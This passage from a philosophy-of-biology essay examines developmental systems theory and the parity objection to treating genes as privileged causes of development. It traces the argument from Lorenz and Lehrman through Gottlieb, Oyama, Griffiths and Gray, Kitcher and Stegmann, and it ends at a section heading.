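# Developmental systems theory and the parity objection to gene privilege

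## What are genes said to do that other causes of development do not?

Developmental systems theory is a view in biology, psychology and the philosophy of science about how organisms develop their traits. It took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, chiefly in the work of the psychologist Susan Oyama, the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray. They offered it as an alternative to the familiar picture in which an organism's genes hold the information, or the program, for building it. In that picture, everything else that goes into the organism's growth (the rest of the egg cell, food, warmth, a parent's care) supplies material and suitable conditions. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in 1970 of a genetic program that "governs" development, with genes as its units, and Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, describe this as the consensus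 since biologists merged Darwin's theory with genetics in the mid-twentieth century.

Everyone in the dispute accepts interactionism, the view that neither genes nor environment suffices to produce a trait. They disagree about whether genes nonetheless do something special. The parity objection is that genes do not, or not in the way defenders of gene privilege suppose. For any role that supposedly sets genes apart, such as carrying information, controlling development or passing from parent to offspring, either some non-genetic causes also play it or genes do not really play it.

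Developmental systems theorists use the term "developmental resource" for anything that interacts with a developing organism and helps produce its typical traits. These resources include genes, cytoplasm (the contents of the cell outside the nucleus), parental care and temperature. A developmental system is, roughly, the set of resources that recur in each generation and explain why the traits recur.

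### From DNA to protein, and from protein to trait

The case for treating genes as special begins with chemistry that all sides accept. A DNA molecule consists of two strands, each a long chain of units that differ only in their bases, which are adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and G with C, so the order of bases on one strand fixes the order on its partner. This is what biologists mean when they call DNA a template. To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA that has the base uracil (U) in place of T. An enzyme named RNA polymerase attaches near the start of the gene, separates the strands and moves along one of them, joining units of RNA in the complementary order. In animals and plants, this first copy usually contains stretches called introns. A large molecular complex in the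 nucleus cuts them out and joins the remaining stretches, called exons. The product is messenger RNA, which leaves the nucleus for a ribosome, the structure on which the cell assembles proteins.

The ribosome works along the messenger RNA three bases at a time. Each triplet, or codon, pairs with a small adaptor molecule that carries one particular amino acid, and the ribosome links these amino acids into a chain. Four bases taken three at a time give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons. In the standard table, sixty-one of them correspond to twenty amino acids and three end the chain. Most amino acids therefore have several codons, and some changes in DNA make no difference to the protein. Other changes can cause serious illness, as in sickle-cell disease, where a single changed base turns the codon GAG into GUG and puts valine in place of glutamic acid in one of the chains in haemoglobin. Francis Crick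 stated the general principle in 1958 as the "sequence hypothesis", which Griffiths and Stotz summarise in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory* as the claim that the order of units in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein.

Even the order of amino acids in a protein does not depend on DNA alone. A cell can often join the exons of one gene in more than one way, a process called alternative splicing. RNA from a single human gene yields the hormone calcitonin in the thyroid, while in nerve cells a different selection of exons yields a molecule that widens blood vessels. The DNA is the same in both tissues, and the difference comes from what else the cells contain. Griffiths and Hochman emphasize that signals from the environment can change the splicing, or lead to chemical editing of the RNA, and so help determine the order of amino acids. They are right, but splicing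 selects and joins stretches whose internal order came from the DNA template, and no splicing factor makes a long sequence from scratch. Philosophers still disagree about how much that limit matters.

A protein's sequence does not by itself determine a trait. Two people with the same sickle-cell mutation can differ greatly in how ill they become, depending on factors such as infection, dehydration, thin air and how much fetal haemoglobin they still make. The developmental psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb (1991) pointed out in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* that gene activity alone does not produce blue eyes, arms or neurons, because cells take on their different forms partly through influences from other cells and from their position in the embryo. The environment also affects gene activity, because day length, food and behaviour alter the hormones in an animal's blood,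 some of which enter the cell nucleus and activate DNA.

Gottlieb later assembled evidence of this second kind in *Normally occurring environmental and behavioral influences on gene activity* (1998) and set it against the "central dogma" of molecular biology, the formula that runs from DNA to RNA to protein. A signal that activates a gene affects whether the cell makes a protein, when, and how much of it. This does not contradict Crick's claim about where the order of amino acids comes from. The evidence does count against a much bolder idea, that because a gene specifies a protein it also specifies a wing or a courtship dance, and the dispute began over behaviour.

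### Lorenz, Lehrman and the word "innate"

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, was one of the founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution. He was interested in animals that do the right thing without having had a chance to learn it. When an egg rolls out of her nest, a greylag goose hooks it with her bill and pulls it back, and every greylag makes the same movements every time. A female stickleback, a small fish, responds with courtship when she sees a male's red belly. According to Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Lorenz at first explained such behaviour as innate, meaning that the animal inherits it in its genes and it unfolds from within, whereas acquired behaviour develops in response to particular encounters with the world. Brigandt's *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* adds that he thought instinctive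 patterns were rigid and that experience does not make them more flexible.

In 1953 Daniel Lehrman, an American comparative psychologist, published a critique of this theory in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. Lehrman accepted that inexperienced animals behave in these stereotyped ways, but he disputed that calling the behaviour innate explained it. The behaviour appears at the end of a long series of steps, and at each step the organism, as it then is, interacts with its surroundings to produce the next. It is not already present in some hidden form in the fertilised egg or the genes. This is why Lehrman insisted that the interaction is between organism and environment and not, as people usually put it, between heredity and environment. A cold night, for example, acts on a half-grown chick, not directly on its genes, and the effect depends on how far the chick has developed.

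Lehrman also pointed out that in every developmental process that anyone had studied closely, some environmental factor could prevent the normal outcome by its presence or absence. So if "innate" means "develops independently of the environment", no trait is innate. This is correct, but it refutes only a version of nativism that its defenders could give up without much loss. They could say that development needs the right environment in the way that a film needs a working projector, but that the content still comes from the genes. Lorenz soon said something very similar.

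Lehrman's practical complaint, that calling a behaviour "innate" gives scientists a reason to stop investigating how it develops, did more lasting damage. The Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had already asked in 1922 how animals acquire their instincts. Lehrman cited with approval Kuo's account of pecking in newly hatched chicks, which traced it to head movements that the heartbeat forces on the embryo inside the egg. Lorenz reasonably replied that if this were the full explanation, it would be a coincidence that pecking gets the chick fed. But Kuo's account is compatible with an explanation by selection, which could favour embryos whose posture and heartbeat lead them to peck. The heartbeat would then explain how pecking develops, and selection would explain why chicks develop in that way.

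*A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) places at the centre of the argument a personal rivalry between Lorenz and T. C. Schneirla, Lehrman's doctoral adviser, who thought the notion of innate instincts misdescribed development. The year after Lehrman's paper came out, a French foundation brought ethologists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists together in Paris to argue about it. By then the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was also attacking Lorenz's sharp distinction between instinct and learning, and British students of behaviour were increasingly siding with Lehrman.

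### Lorenz's two sources of information

Lorenz answered in a short book in 1965. He conceded that it is never strictly correct to call a piece of behaviour innate, since nothing in the finished animal comes from internal resources alone. But behaviour fits the world in very specific ways, and he still distinguished between sources of the information behind that fit. Brigandt holds that Lorenz never gave up the dichotomy between innate and learned. That seems right, except that Lorenz now applied it to the origin of the information in behaviours rather than to the behaviours themselves.

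His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Animal behaviour fits particular features of the environment, and the fit needs an explanation.
2. Only two processes produce such a fit: natural selection, acting on a lineage over many generations, and learning, within one animal's life.
3. If an animal behaves fittingly without having had any chance to learn about the feature in question, the fit is due to selection.
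4. What a lineage gains through selection, it stores in its genes.
5. So the genes contain information about the environment, and this is what is innate.

Lorenz (1965) takes the fourth step very quickly. *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* compares selection to induction, as a way for a species to find out about its surroundings. Lorenz then adds that the species stores the results in the genes, which geneticists therefore "aptly" describe as coded information.

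Lorenz proposed the deprivation experiment to establish the third step in a given case. The experimenter raises a young animal without access to information about "certain well-defined givens of its natural environment" and then presents it with what it has missed. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (2023) describes a version with sticklebacks, in which a male grows up without ever seeing a red-bellied rival. If he attacks normally when he first meets one, or a red-bellied dummy, then on Lorenz's view learning played no part in his response to red. Browne stresses that the aim was to withhold only the experience from which the animal could have learned the specific thing at issue, since depriving it of all experience would be impossible and pointless.

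Lorenz granted that the building plan in the genome needs countless outside factors to produce a fish. A male stickleback, for example, needs oxygen in the water, small crustaceans to eat, and light. But Lorenz thought that none of these contains the information that rivals are red underneath, and that development cannot extract from food and oxygen something that is not in them. He concluded that the plan comes from the genes, while these outside factors supply what is needed to carry it out. Many later defences of genetic information refine this idea.

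Browne retells a case from Mayr that makes it very attractive to think that genes carry information about past environments. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, male sticklebacks have been black for about 8,000 years. Mayr reported that black females from this population, when free to choose between a black male and a red-bellied one, chose the red one five times out of six. They cannot have learned this from the males around them. Something in them reflects the mating conditions of their distant ancestors, and their genes are the obvious explanation. But the result does not show that they inherit information about mates, because a general attraction to red, which could help a fish find food, would produce the same choice.

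The weak point is the move from selection to genes. A positive result in a deprivation experiment shows that one kind of experience was not needed, but not what else produced the trait. Lehrman accepted in 1970 that selection favors certain genomes, but said these are the ones that lead to well-adapted animals in a normal developmental environment, through a process that may include experience. If that environment recurs reliably, selection has been acting on what genome and environment produce together, and the success of the combination is no reason to credit only one part of it. Griffiths and Hochman call this error the "phylogeny fallacy", a term Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry coined in 1990 for answering a question about how a trait develops with an explanation of why it evolved.

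The brown-headed cowbird shows that the two questions can have different answers. Females lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so the young do not grow up listening to cowbirds. A male can still produce a fair approximation of the species' song without having heard it, and Browne uses this ability to illustrate what people traditionally call innate. Yet Griffiths and Stotz cite the same species as one whose normal behavioural development requires the structure of the flock. A deprivation experiment that withheld only song would show that the male needs no model to copy, but it would not test whether he needs company.

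### Gottlieb's ducklings

Gottlieb's experiments on mallards are the best-known evidence that something like this can happen in a textbook instinct. Ducklings have to follow their mother off the nest soon after hatching, and she summons them with an assembly call. Gottlieb hatched mallard and wood duck eggs in incubators, so the birds had never heard a mother, and then played each duckling the maternal calls of both species together. The ducklings went to the call of their own species, so the preference is innate by Lorenz's test.

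Gottlieb then identified which features of the calls the birds respond to. For mallards it is the repetition rate, 4 notes per second, give or take half a note. For wood ducks it is a downward sweep in pitch at 1,200 hertz, give or take 200. The ducklings' own peeping, which begins before they hatch, also has these features in an abstract form. An embryo in an incubator can't hear its mother, but it can still hear itself and its neighbours. Gottlieb removed those sounds too, by coating the membranes of the embryos' voice organs with a kind of glue while they were still in the egg and keeping them apart from other birds. Embryos that could hear neither themselves nor their siblings did not develop the usual, highly selective response to the mallard call.

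Gottlieb also tried to make silenced mallards prefer the maternal call of another species. In work from 1987 he exposed them to the call of either a chicken or a wood duck and found that he could induce a preference for either. He tested the birds with only those two calls, so they might still have preferred the mallard call if it had been available. In 1991 he added the mallard call to the test. Silenced ducklings that had not heard the contact call, one of the mallard embryo's own vocalisations, could still become attached to the call of another species, while ducklings that had heard it resisted. Gottlieb admitted that he had not believed such an attachment possible until he began to think that ordinary experience might have a stabilising role.

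That role is called canalization. The embryologist Conrad Waddington used the word in the 1940s for the way development reaches its normal end point despite disturbances, and he attributed this buffering to genes. Psychologists adopted the idea, often as a new name for what they had called innate. Gottlieb found that experience can buffer development too. Hearing its own voice makes the duckling responsive to the mallard call and unresponsive to others. So some of the buffering that genes were supposed to provide against the environment comes from the environment, or from the part of it that the embryo makes for itself.

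How far does this go against Lorenz? He could answer that the embryo's peeping is a relevant experience after all, since it has the crucial feature in it, and that Gottlieb had simply run a better deprivation experiment. He could add that mallards peep as they do because of selection, so the information has come down the evolutionary channel and merely takes a detour through the ear. I think neither reply is silly, and — in fairness to Lorenz —

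 the second may well be true. But it gives up the match between his two channels and the line dividing genes from everything else. If information that selection has gathered can travel by way of a sound in the egg, then finding that a trait is adapted and unlearned no longer tells anyone that its source is in the genes alone. The experiments do not show that genes contribute no more than sounds do. Genes presumably have a good deal to do with why a mallard peeps like a mallard, and Gottlieb did not vary them.

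Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, a recent article on sex and gender research, reports that silencing the embryos "eliminated" the preference for the parents' calls. Gottlieb claimed only a loss of the usual high selectivity, which is a weaker result but enough for the argument.

### From Lehrman to *Cycles of Contingency*

Gottlieb had begun to generalise from such work in 1970, when he distinguished two ways of thinking about epigenesis, the gradual appearance of new structure in an embryo. On the "predetermined" view, what the egg holds at fertilisation mostly settles how the embryo will turn out, and its surroundings merely sustain it. On the "probabilistic" view, the path that development takes depends at each stage on what the organism encounters then. Waddington had used the phrase "developmental system" in 1952, but he meant an organism's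 interacting genes and gene products. Griffiths and Stotz judge that he remained a gene-centred thinker who never made the environment part of the system.

Oyama's *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) extended these criticisms of instinct to genetic information in general. The title states the thesis that the information expressed in an organism's form arises during its development (ontogeny) rather than being present from the start. How any one factor, such as a gene or a temperature, affects the outcome depends on the rest of the system at that moment. Oyama also documented that theorists would treat a feature as very important when a gene had it but ignore it when something else did. Once the feature proved widespread, they dropped it and proposed another. The parity objection originated in her demand that they apply the same standard to genes and other factors.

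Philosophers of biology took up the argument in the 1990s. Gray defended Oyama's approach in a 1992 essay, "Death of the Gene". In the same year the psychologists Donald Ford and Richard Lerner published *Developmental Systems Theory*, a framework for research on human development, and the name soon spread to Oyama's critique. Griffiths and Gray gave the theory its standard philosophical statement in 1994. They argued that genes are not the sole or main source of information in development, and that what evolves is the whole life cycle, including the organism's relations to things no parent has made, such as nest sites. In 2001 Oyama, Griffiths and Gray edited the collection *Cycles of Contingency*. Its chapter "Darwinism and developmental systems" (Griffiths and Gray 2001) restates the theory for evolutionary biologists, and other chapters are by Gottlieb and by sympathetic critics such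 as the philosopher Kim Sterelny.

Griffiths and Stotz note that scientific and philosophical readers wanted different things from developmental systems theory. Most scientific work in the tradition was about behaviour, including that of children, while the philosophers argued about genes in molecular and evolutionary biology. The theory's advocates have not agreed on what to do with the idea of information. Many treated it as an obstacle and dropped it. Rama, in *Probabilistic Epigenetics An Informational Approach*, regards this neglect as a drawback of rejecting determinism, and wants to restore the concept in a form that fits Gottlieb's view of development.

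## What is a developmental system, and can one be studied?

Developmental systems theorists explain why mallards keep producing mallards without appealing to a genetic plan. They argue that each generation rebuilds its traits from much the same starting materials, under much the same conditions, as the last. Oyama's *Evolution's Eye* (2000) describes a developmental system as a varied and causally tangled mix of things that together produce an organism's life cycle. The mix includes the organism itself, because what an embryo has already become affects what it can become next. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, Griffiths and Gray use the term for the whole matrix of resources that interact to reconstruct the life cycle.

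In 1994 Griffiths and Gray sorted these resources into four groups by where they come from. Parents supply the first group, which includes genes, the rest of the egg cell and, in mammals, milk. Griffiths and Stotz add the mound that the male brush turkey, an Australian bird, builds to incubate the eggs. Many members of a species together produce the second group. For example, the seeds of many eucalypts cannot germinate until a bushfire has scorched them, and the trees make such fires frequent by dropping resinous debris and growing ribbons of bark that carry the flames to new areas. The third group persists whatever the species does, and includes sunlight, gravity and the discarded shells that hermit crabs live in. Development itself generates the fourth group, which includes the peeping that prepares a mallard embryo for its mother's call.

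In this scheme, genes belong with the other resources that parents supply, such as milk, and have no group of their own. That proves nothing about genes, since sorting the same resources by chemical composition could give DNA its own group. Developmental systems theorists sort by origin because they want to explain why traits recur in every generation, and that requires knowing what brings back each of a trait's causes.

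### Order without a blueprint

At first it is hard to see how a mere collection of resources could produce anything as orderly as an animal. In 1981 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had turned to studying the nervous system, compared its development with ecological succession, the regular sequence in which plants and animals colonise an island or a cleared forest. On abandoned farmland in the south-eastern United States, for example, annual weeds come first, then taller perennials and grasses, then pines, and after many decades oaks and hickories.

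The sequence is regular because each set of plants alters the conditions for the next. Pine seedlings need full sun, so they do well in an open field. Grown pines shade the ground, so their own seedlings fail there. Oak and hickory seedlings tolerate shade, so they grow up under the pines and take over as the pines die. Genes help to explain why an oak seedling tolerates shade, but nobody supposes that the genes of the weeds, the pines or the oaks contain a representation of the order in which these plants appear.

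Stent's comparison shows that an orderly, repeatable outcome does not imply a plan of that outcome. It does not show that organisms lack a plan, and a defender of the genetic program can point out that succession is much less precise than the development of an embryo. Two abandoned fields never end up with the same number of oaks, whereas an adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* normally has exactly 959 body cells. But selection could have produced this precision without a plan, by favouring the worms whose developmental steps followed one another most reliably. It could not have made succession more precise in the same way, because forests do not leave offspring forests that compete with one another.

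The field example helps explain Oyama's thesis about information. Shade is a kind of signal to an acorn, but the field has no shade at first, and the shade that comes later is a signal only to plants that can respond to it. Embryos behave similarly. Griffiths and Stotz quote an autobiographical passage in which Waddington describes how embryonic tissue can switch to a new path of development only during a limited period of "competence", after which the same stimulus does nothing. Waddington admitted that he might have seen sooner that the specific result could come from the state of the tissue and the ways that state can change, rather than from the switch.

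One essay in *Evolution's Eye* is titled "What Does the Phenocopy Copy?" A phenocopy is an organism in which an environmental factor has produced a trait that a mutation can also produce. For example, if a fruit fly's egg is exposed to ether vapour at the right moment, the adult can have a second thorax, the segment that bears the wings, as some mutants do. Ether and the mutation each disturb a system that could, at that stage, develop either way. Ether contains no plan for a thorax and does not have this effect on frogs, so it would be strange to conclude that the mutant gene held a plan and the ether imitated it.

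Oyama holds that developmental information has a developmental history. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021), in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, stress that this differs from dividing that information between genes and environment. Someone who places half the information in the genes and half in the environment still believes that it exists before development starts.

This claim can be read modestly or boldly. The modest reading is that what a gene or a temperature contributes to a trait depends on the state of the organism when it acts, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. The bold reading is that nothing that exists before development should be called information. That cannot follow from facts about embryos alone, because the order of bases in DNA exists before development and fixes a good deal about the order of amino acids, and whether to call it information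 depends on what the word means.

### What evolves

Textbooks commonly define evolution as change in the frequency of genes in a population. Griffiths and Gray propose instead that the unit of evolution is the life cycle, the series of events from conception to death that recurs, with small changes, down a lineage. They point out that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants do better than others, and that offspring tend to resemble their parents. Darwin worked out the theory without knowing what caused the resemblance. On this view, gene copying is one of the events through which a life cycle repeats.

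A case Griffiths and Gray used in the 1990s shows what the proposal adds. Mistle thrushes in parts of northern France and western Germany lived in forests until the 1920s, when a few apparently settled in parkland. Young thrushes become attached to the kind of place where they grow up, a process called habitat imprinting, so the offspring of the parkland birds also looked for parkland, and the new population spread quickly. Even if the two populations had the same genes and the same imprinting mechanism, the parkland birds would still have outbred the forest birds because of the habitat they happened to imprint on.

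This history is open to doubt, since records of where birds nested cannot rule out a genetic difference between the first parkland birds and the rest. But the argument requires only that such a case be possible, which is hard to deny. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who would accommodate such cases by counting habitats, like genes, as things that make copies of themselves. When thrushes prosper in parks, the relationship between thrush and park multiplies, as Griffiths and Stotz say, but the parks do not. They think it absurd to treat that relationship as a copying entity separate from the thrush and the park, and they conclude that the theory must take a process, the life cycle, as basic. The life cycle then determines what belongs to the developmental system, so a park becomes part of a thrush's system when the thrush's development draws on it.

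### The Elvis Presley problem

Almost anything can affect how a person develops. Sterelny raised this problem with Griffiths and Gray using the example of Elvis Presley, whose records had a lasting effect on many people's musical taste. If a developmental system contains everything that interacts with a growing organism and makes a difference to it, then Elvis is part of the human developmental system, along with every teacher, virus and passing car. Biologists could not describe such a system or compare it with another.

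Griffiths and Gray replied in 1994 that a developmental system contains only the resources that help to explain traits that recur in the lineage. There is an evolutionary explanation of why people have thumbs, but a scar on someone's hand might be there because a knife slipped. The knife is therefore outside the human developmental system, even though it changed the hand permanently. The capacity to form scar tissue does recur in every generation and has an evolutionary explanation, so the resources that build it are part of the system.

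A taste for Elvis, an example the reply takes up from Sterelny, looks like the scar. Whether hearing Elvis belongs to the system depends on how one describes the trait. Humans in every generation pick up songs from the people around them, and if that has an evolutionary explanation, then hearing *some* music belongs to the system. Elvis is only one of countless singers who could have filled that role. Similarly, a child needs to hear a language, but for the species as a whole it doesn't matter whether it is English or Tamil. Biologists who ask what a trait is an adaptation for also have to settle on a description first, so this dependence on description is not a defect peculiar to developmental systems.

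Sunlight is a harder case. It helps to explain why oaks have leaves and grow upwards, and those traits recur, but the sun itself has no evolutionary explanation, since it would shine in the same way if there had never been an oak. If a developmental system can include only things that evolution explains, it must exclude sunlight, even though there would be no oaks without it. Griffiths and Gray answered that the *interaction* has an evolutionary explanation even where the resource has none. Selection shaped how oaks position their leaves and use the light. They make the same point about nests. A bird may build a nest, maintain one that an earlier generation built, or live where holes in trees already provide them, and in each case there may be an evolutionary explanation of how the nest comes to play its part.

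This works well for sunlight, hermit crabs and thrushes, where the lineage could have had a different relationship to the resource and in some cases did. It works less well for conditions that have never varied and to which no lineage could have related differently. Every thumb needs the forces that hold atoms together, for example, but selection cannot explain any organism's dependence on them. This test therefore excludes those forces from the developmental system. That is surely the right result, but it means that "everything needed to rebuild the life cycle" is too broad a definition.

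The looser definitions also fail to keep the developmental system bounded. Under the stricter 1994 account, an interaction counts only if it helps to produce an *evolved* outcome. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, Griffiths and Gray apply the word "inherited" to any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps to explain why each resembles the last. If a town's lead water pipes stunted children's growth for five generations, the pipes would count as inherited, because they were reliably present and help to explain why the children resemble their parents. They would not meet the 1994 condition unless any effect that recurs for long enough counts as evolved.

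With that wording, the reply to Sterelny rebuts the charge that the system includes everything. It gives a reason to exclude the knife and include the sunlight, and that reason doesn't depend on whether something is a gene or lies inside the skin. But biologists can't determine the system's boundary just by looking at an organism. To tell whether an interaction belongs, they have to know something about the history of the lineage, which is often conjectural.

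It also has a drawback for some of the theory's own supporters. Ford and Lerner study human development, where much of the interest is in how one child comes to differ from another. Many of those differences are like the scar. A psychologist can study them with the same methods, but not all of their causes will belong to the developmental system in Griffiths and Gray's sense.

### Kitcher's defence of ordinary interactionism

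Even if developmental systems have boundaries, they may still be of no use to laboratory researchers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this objection in "Battling the Undead", a 2001 essay reprinted in his *In Mendel's Mirror* (2003). The title refers to a joke by Oyama, who had compared genetic determinism to a creature that gets up again whenever it is killed, and had called for a stake through its heart. Oyama took the heart to be the idea that information exists before development and passes into the organism. Kitcher agreed that determinist claims keep coming back on poor evidence and do social harm, but he thought ordinary interactionism could already refute them case by case.

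Its main tool is the norm of reaction, a graph that shows how a trait varies with the environment for organisms with a given genotype, or set of gene variants. In the crudest form of genetic determinism, the line is flat, so the trait is the same in any environment. In a milder version, the lines can slope but are parallel, so one genotype always has the same advantage over another. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that real lines are likely to be neither flat nor parallel.

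Suppose that plants of type A grow to 10 centimetres at 10 degrees, 20 at 15 degrees and 30 at 20 degrees, and that plants of type B grow to 30, 20 and 10 centimetres at the same temperatures. A botanist who works only at 15 degrees will find that genotype makes no difference. At 10 degrees B is 20 centimetres taller, and at 20 degrees A is. If equal numbers of each type grow at 10 degrees and at 20, the average height is 20 centimetres for each type and for each temperature. Judging by these averages alone, neither genes nor temperature would seem to matter. But the two together account for all the variation in height, and the question of how much of the height is due to genes has no correct answer.

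Kitcher accepted all this and credited Lewontin with it. But he rejected the further claim, which he found in Lewontin and in the developmental systems theorists, that dividing causes into genotype and environment is itself a mistake. Lewontin had argued, for instance, that organisms and their environments depend on each other. A stone in his garden is part of the environment of a thrush, which breaks snails on it, but not of a phoebe, which collects the grass growing around it. Kitcher replied that the stone was there before either bird arrived, and that only its relevance depends on the bird. He argued that a researcher can define the environment as everything apart from the organism's DNA and then find out which parts have an effect.

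Lewontin also pointed to fruit flies that have different numbers of bristles on their left and right sides, although both sides have the same genes and, as far as anyone can tell, develop at the same temperature and humidity. Kitcher suggested that molecules spread unevenly through the egg might explain the difference. If the difference is due to pure chance, the graph could show a range of probable outcomes for each environment instead of a single value.

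Kitcher answered the complaint that such graphs single out genes unfairly with a principle of "causal democracy". When many factors produce an effect, a researcher may pick any one of them and study how the effect depends on it while the others vary. Genes are a legitimate choice, and so is diet or the chemistry of the egg. He admitted that researchers nearly always choose genes in practice, and asked why they do so when the principle allows any factor. He also granted that anyone who draws a norm of reaction has to order environments along an axis, usually without knowing which of their features matter. But he considered this ignorance about particular cases, which a new theory of development would not cure. He concluded that neither Lewontin nor Oyama had offered "anything that aspiring researchers can put to work".

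### Griffiths's reply

Griffiths (2002), in *The Fearless Vampire Conservator*, conceded that the complaint had real substance in connection with evolution, where philosophers had mostly discussed developmental systems. He did not concede it for development, because there the theory was an attempt to spell out the ideas behind decades of research in developmental psychobiology. American comparative psychologists had begun this research between the world wars, and Lehrman and Gottlieb had carried it on. Developmental psychobiologists change one factor in a developing animal to see what happens to its behaviour, whereas behavioural geneticists mostly look for statistical patterns in natural populations.

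Celia Moore did work of this kind on rats. Mother rats lick the hindquarters of male pups more than those of females because a scent in the males' urine attracts them. When Moore reduced the mothers' ability to smell, they licked less, and their sons took longer to complete mating as adults. Moore and colleagues later found that males whose mothers licked them less had fewer of the spinal nerve cells that control the muscles involved in mating. Genes and hormones make the male pup smell as it does, the smell changes the mother's behaviour, and her behaviour helps to build the male nervous system. A researcher who classed male mating behaviour simply as hormonal would have missed the mother's role in its development.

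As a reply to Kitcher, this research shows that scientists can do good experiments on developmental systems, but not that they needed the theory to do them, since much of the research came first and philosophers drew the theory from it. Kitcher's principle of causal democracy would also allow everything in Moore's and Gottlieb's experiments. Gottlieb held the ducklings' genes roughly constant, took away a sound and measured the result, which is the procedure that the principle licenses.

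Griffiths accepted norms of reaction as pictures of how two causes interact while the others stay fixed. He described a developmental system as a norm of reaction with many genetic and non-genetic variables instead of two, and with extra axes for time, because the same cause can have different effects at different stages. This puts his view much closer to Kitcher's than the talk of vampires suggests. They differ mainly over where researchers should look for causes. An interactionist can study the embryo's own voice or the mother's licking, but has no particular reason to suspect that either affects development unless they also think development produces some of its own causes. On Ford and Lerner's version of the theory, researchers should likewise expect an interaction to change the things that interact. This advice has proved good in several cases, but it falls short of the replacement for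 interactionism that some of the theory's advocates promised.

Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez fault both camps for seldom saying what they mean by a cause. They also trace much of the quarrel to the bad inference that, because many causes interact, nobody can distinguish or compare their contributions. In the plant example above, a botanist can say exactly what changing the genotype does at each temperature, even though nobody can say what share of a plant's height comes from its genes.

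Griffiths and Kitcher also disagreed about why determinism survives. According to Griffiths, Kitcher blamed a human preference for simple explanations and the difficulty of communicating complicated science. Griffiths sided with Oyama and blamed the habit of describing genes as information, which makes it natural to think that a gene keeps its meaning whatever its surroundings. Some evidence for this came from a 1999 questionnaire in which he and Stotz asked 81 Australian biologists with doctorates to choose among five short definitions of a gene. Those with experience in developmental biology were much less likely than molecular biologists to choose "a carrier of heritable information". They also took more notice of the cellular context when asked whether two stretches of DNA were the same gene. Griffiths cautioned that this does not settle whether one attitude promotes the other or both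 express a deeper conceptual commitment. The finding is a correlation in a small sample, and although it fits Oyama's diagnosis, it gives little reason to prefer her diagnosis to Kitcher's.

Kitcher's way of stating determinism has since been challenged on other grounds. *Defining Genetic Determinism* (2025) asks whether the norm of reaction, heritability or the idea of a "gene for" a trait can express a version of genetic determinism that is still feasible now that biologists can read whole genomes, and its answer is mostly negative. It judges the "gene for" idea obsolete because that idea implies that a single gene causes a human behavioural trait. If the paper is right, there may be no single determinist thesis for norms of reaction to refute, although they are still a good way to record experimental results.

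Philosophers have also used developmental systems theory for purposes that have little to do with refuting determinism. Amanda Corris, in an article for *Biology & Philosophy*, combines it with enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Both treat organism and surroundings as shaping each other over time, and Corris uses them together to describe how cognition is organised. Nicholas Shea tries to make the theory more testable. He observes that critics often dismiss it on the ground that everyone has long known non-genetic factors to be indispensable. He therefore restates it as the claim that some, but not all, non-genetic resources play the same special role as genes. Biologists could test this claim by looking for such resources, and they might not find any.

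## What does the parity thesis claim?

Shea had to restate the claim partly because the original statements were loose. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez quote two of the best known. In 1985 Oyama argued for "a view of causality that gives formative weight to all necessary influences". In 1994 Griffiths and Gray wrote that nothing divides developmental resources "into two fundamental kinds". Someone could accept the first and reject the second, since two things can both be necessary and still be very different. In *Varieties of Parity* (2012), the philosopher Ulrich Stegmann found seven claims that people had defended or attacked as "parity".

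Stegmann tests most versions of the parity thesis on the copying of DNA. Before a cell divides, it separates the two strands of its DNA, and each old strand serves as the template for a new one. An enzyme, DNA polymerase, moves along the template and joins new units into a chain in the complementary order. Copying requires both the template and the enzyme, but they do different jobs. The template provides a series of sites, each of which pairs properly with only one kind of base, while the polymerase catalyses the formation of the bonds that hold the new chain together. Any version of the thesis that cannot allow for this difference is false.

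### A truism and a straw man

The weakest of the seven claims is interactionism, on which genes and other factors are on a par because development needs both. The template and the polymerase clearly meet this condition, as does every other pair of necessary causes. If the parity thesis claimed only this, it would not be an objection to anybody. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, a critic of developmental systems theory, accepts parity in this sense. According to Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez, he holds that no one who studies the roundworm *C. elegans* thinks its genes act alone, but that genes still come first among equals as a guide to research.

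Causal indistinctness is a much stronger claim, which holds that genetic and non-genetic factors do not differ in what they contribute to development. DNA copying refutes it, because the template supplies the order of bases while the polymerase catalyses bond formation. In *Genes, Causation and Intentionality*, the philosopher Marcel Weber (2005) adds that a gene determines the order of amino acids in a protein, but no protein determines the order of bases in a gene. Weber points out that these are biological facts, so biology alone is enough to refute this version.

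It is hard to find anyone who holds that genes and other developmental factors are causally indistinct. *What is the Developmentalist Challenge?* (Griffiths and Knight 1998) was a reply to an article by Schaffner, and Stegmann quotes its description of this reading as a "'strawman' parody of developmentalism". Griffiths and Knight had a fair case, since Griffiths and Gray had already written in 1994 that their theory does not deny distinctions among developmental processes. But the 1994 article also describes the role of genes as "no more unique than the role of many other factors", and a reader who saw only that sentence could understandably take it as a claim of causal indistinctness.

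In *Causal Democracy and Causal Contributions in Developmental Systems Theory* (2000), Oyama tries to prevent two misreadings of causal symmetry: that it means only that development has many causes, and that it rules out distinctions biologists find useful. She demands that biologists apply one standard to genes and other factors in order to expose hidden assumptions. Kitcher's principle of causal democracy, by contrast, is about which factors a researcher may choose to vary.

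Understood this way, parity is a demand for consistency, which cannot be true or false. Whether biologists can meet it has to be judged case by case. For DNA copying, they would need to explain why they say that the template "determines" the new sequence while the polymerase merely "assists".

### Causes and background conditions

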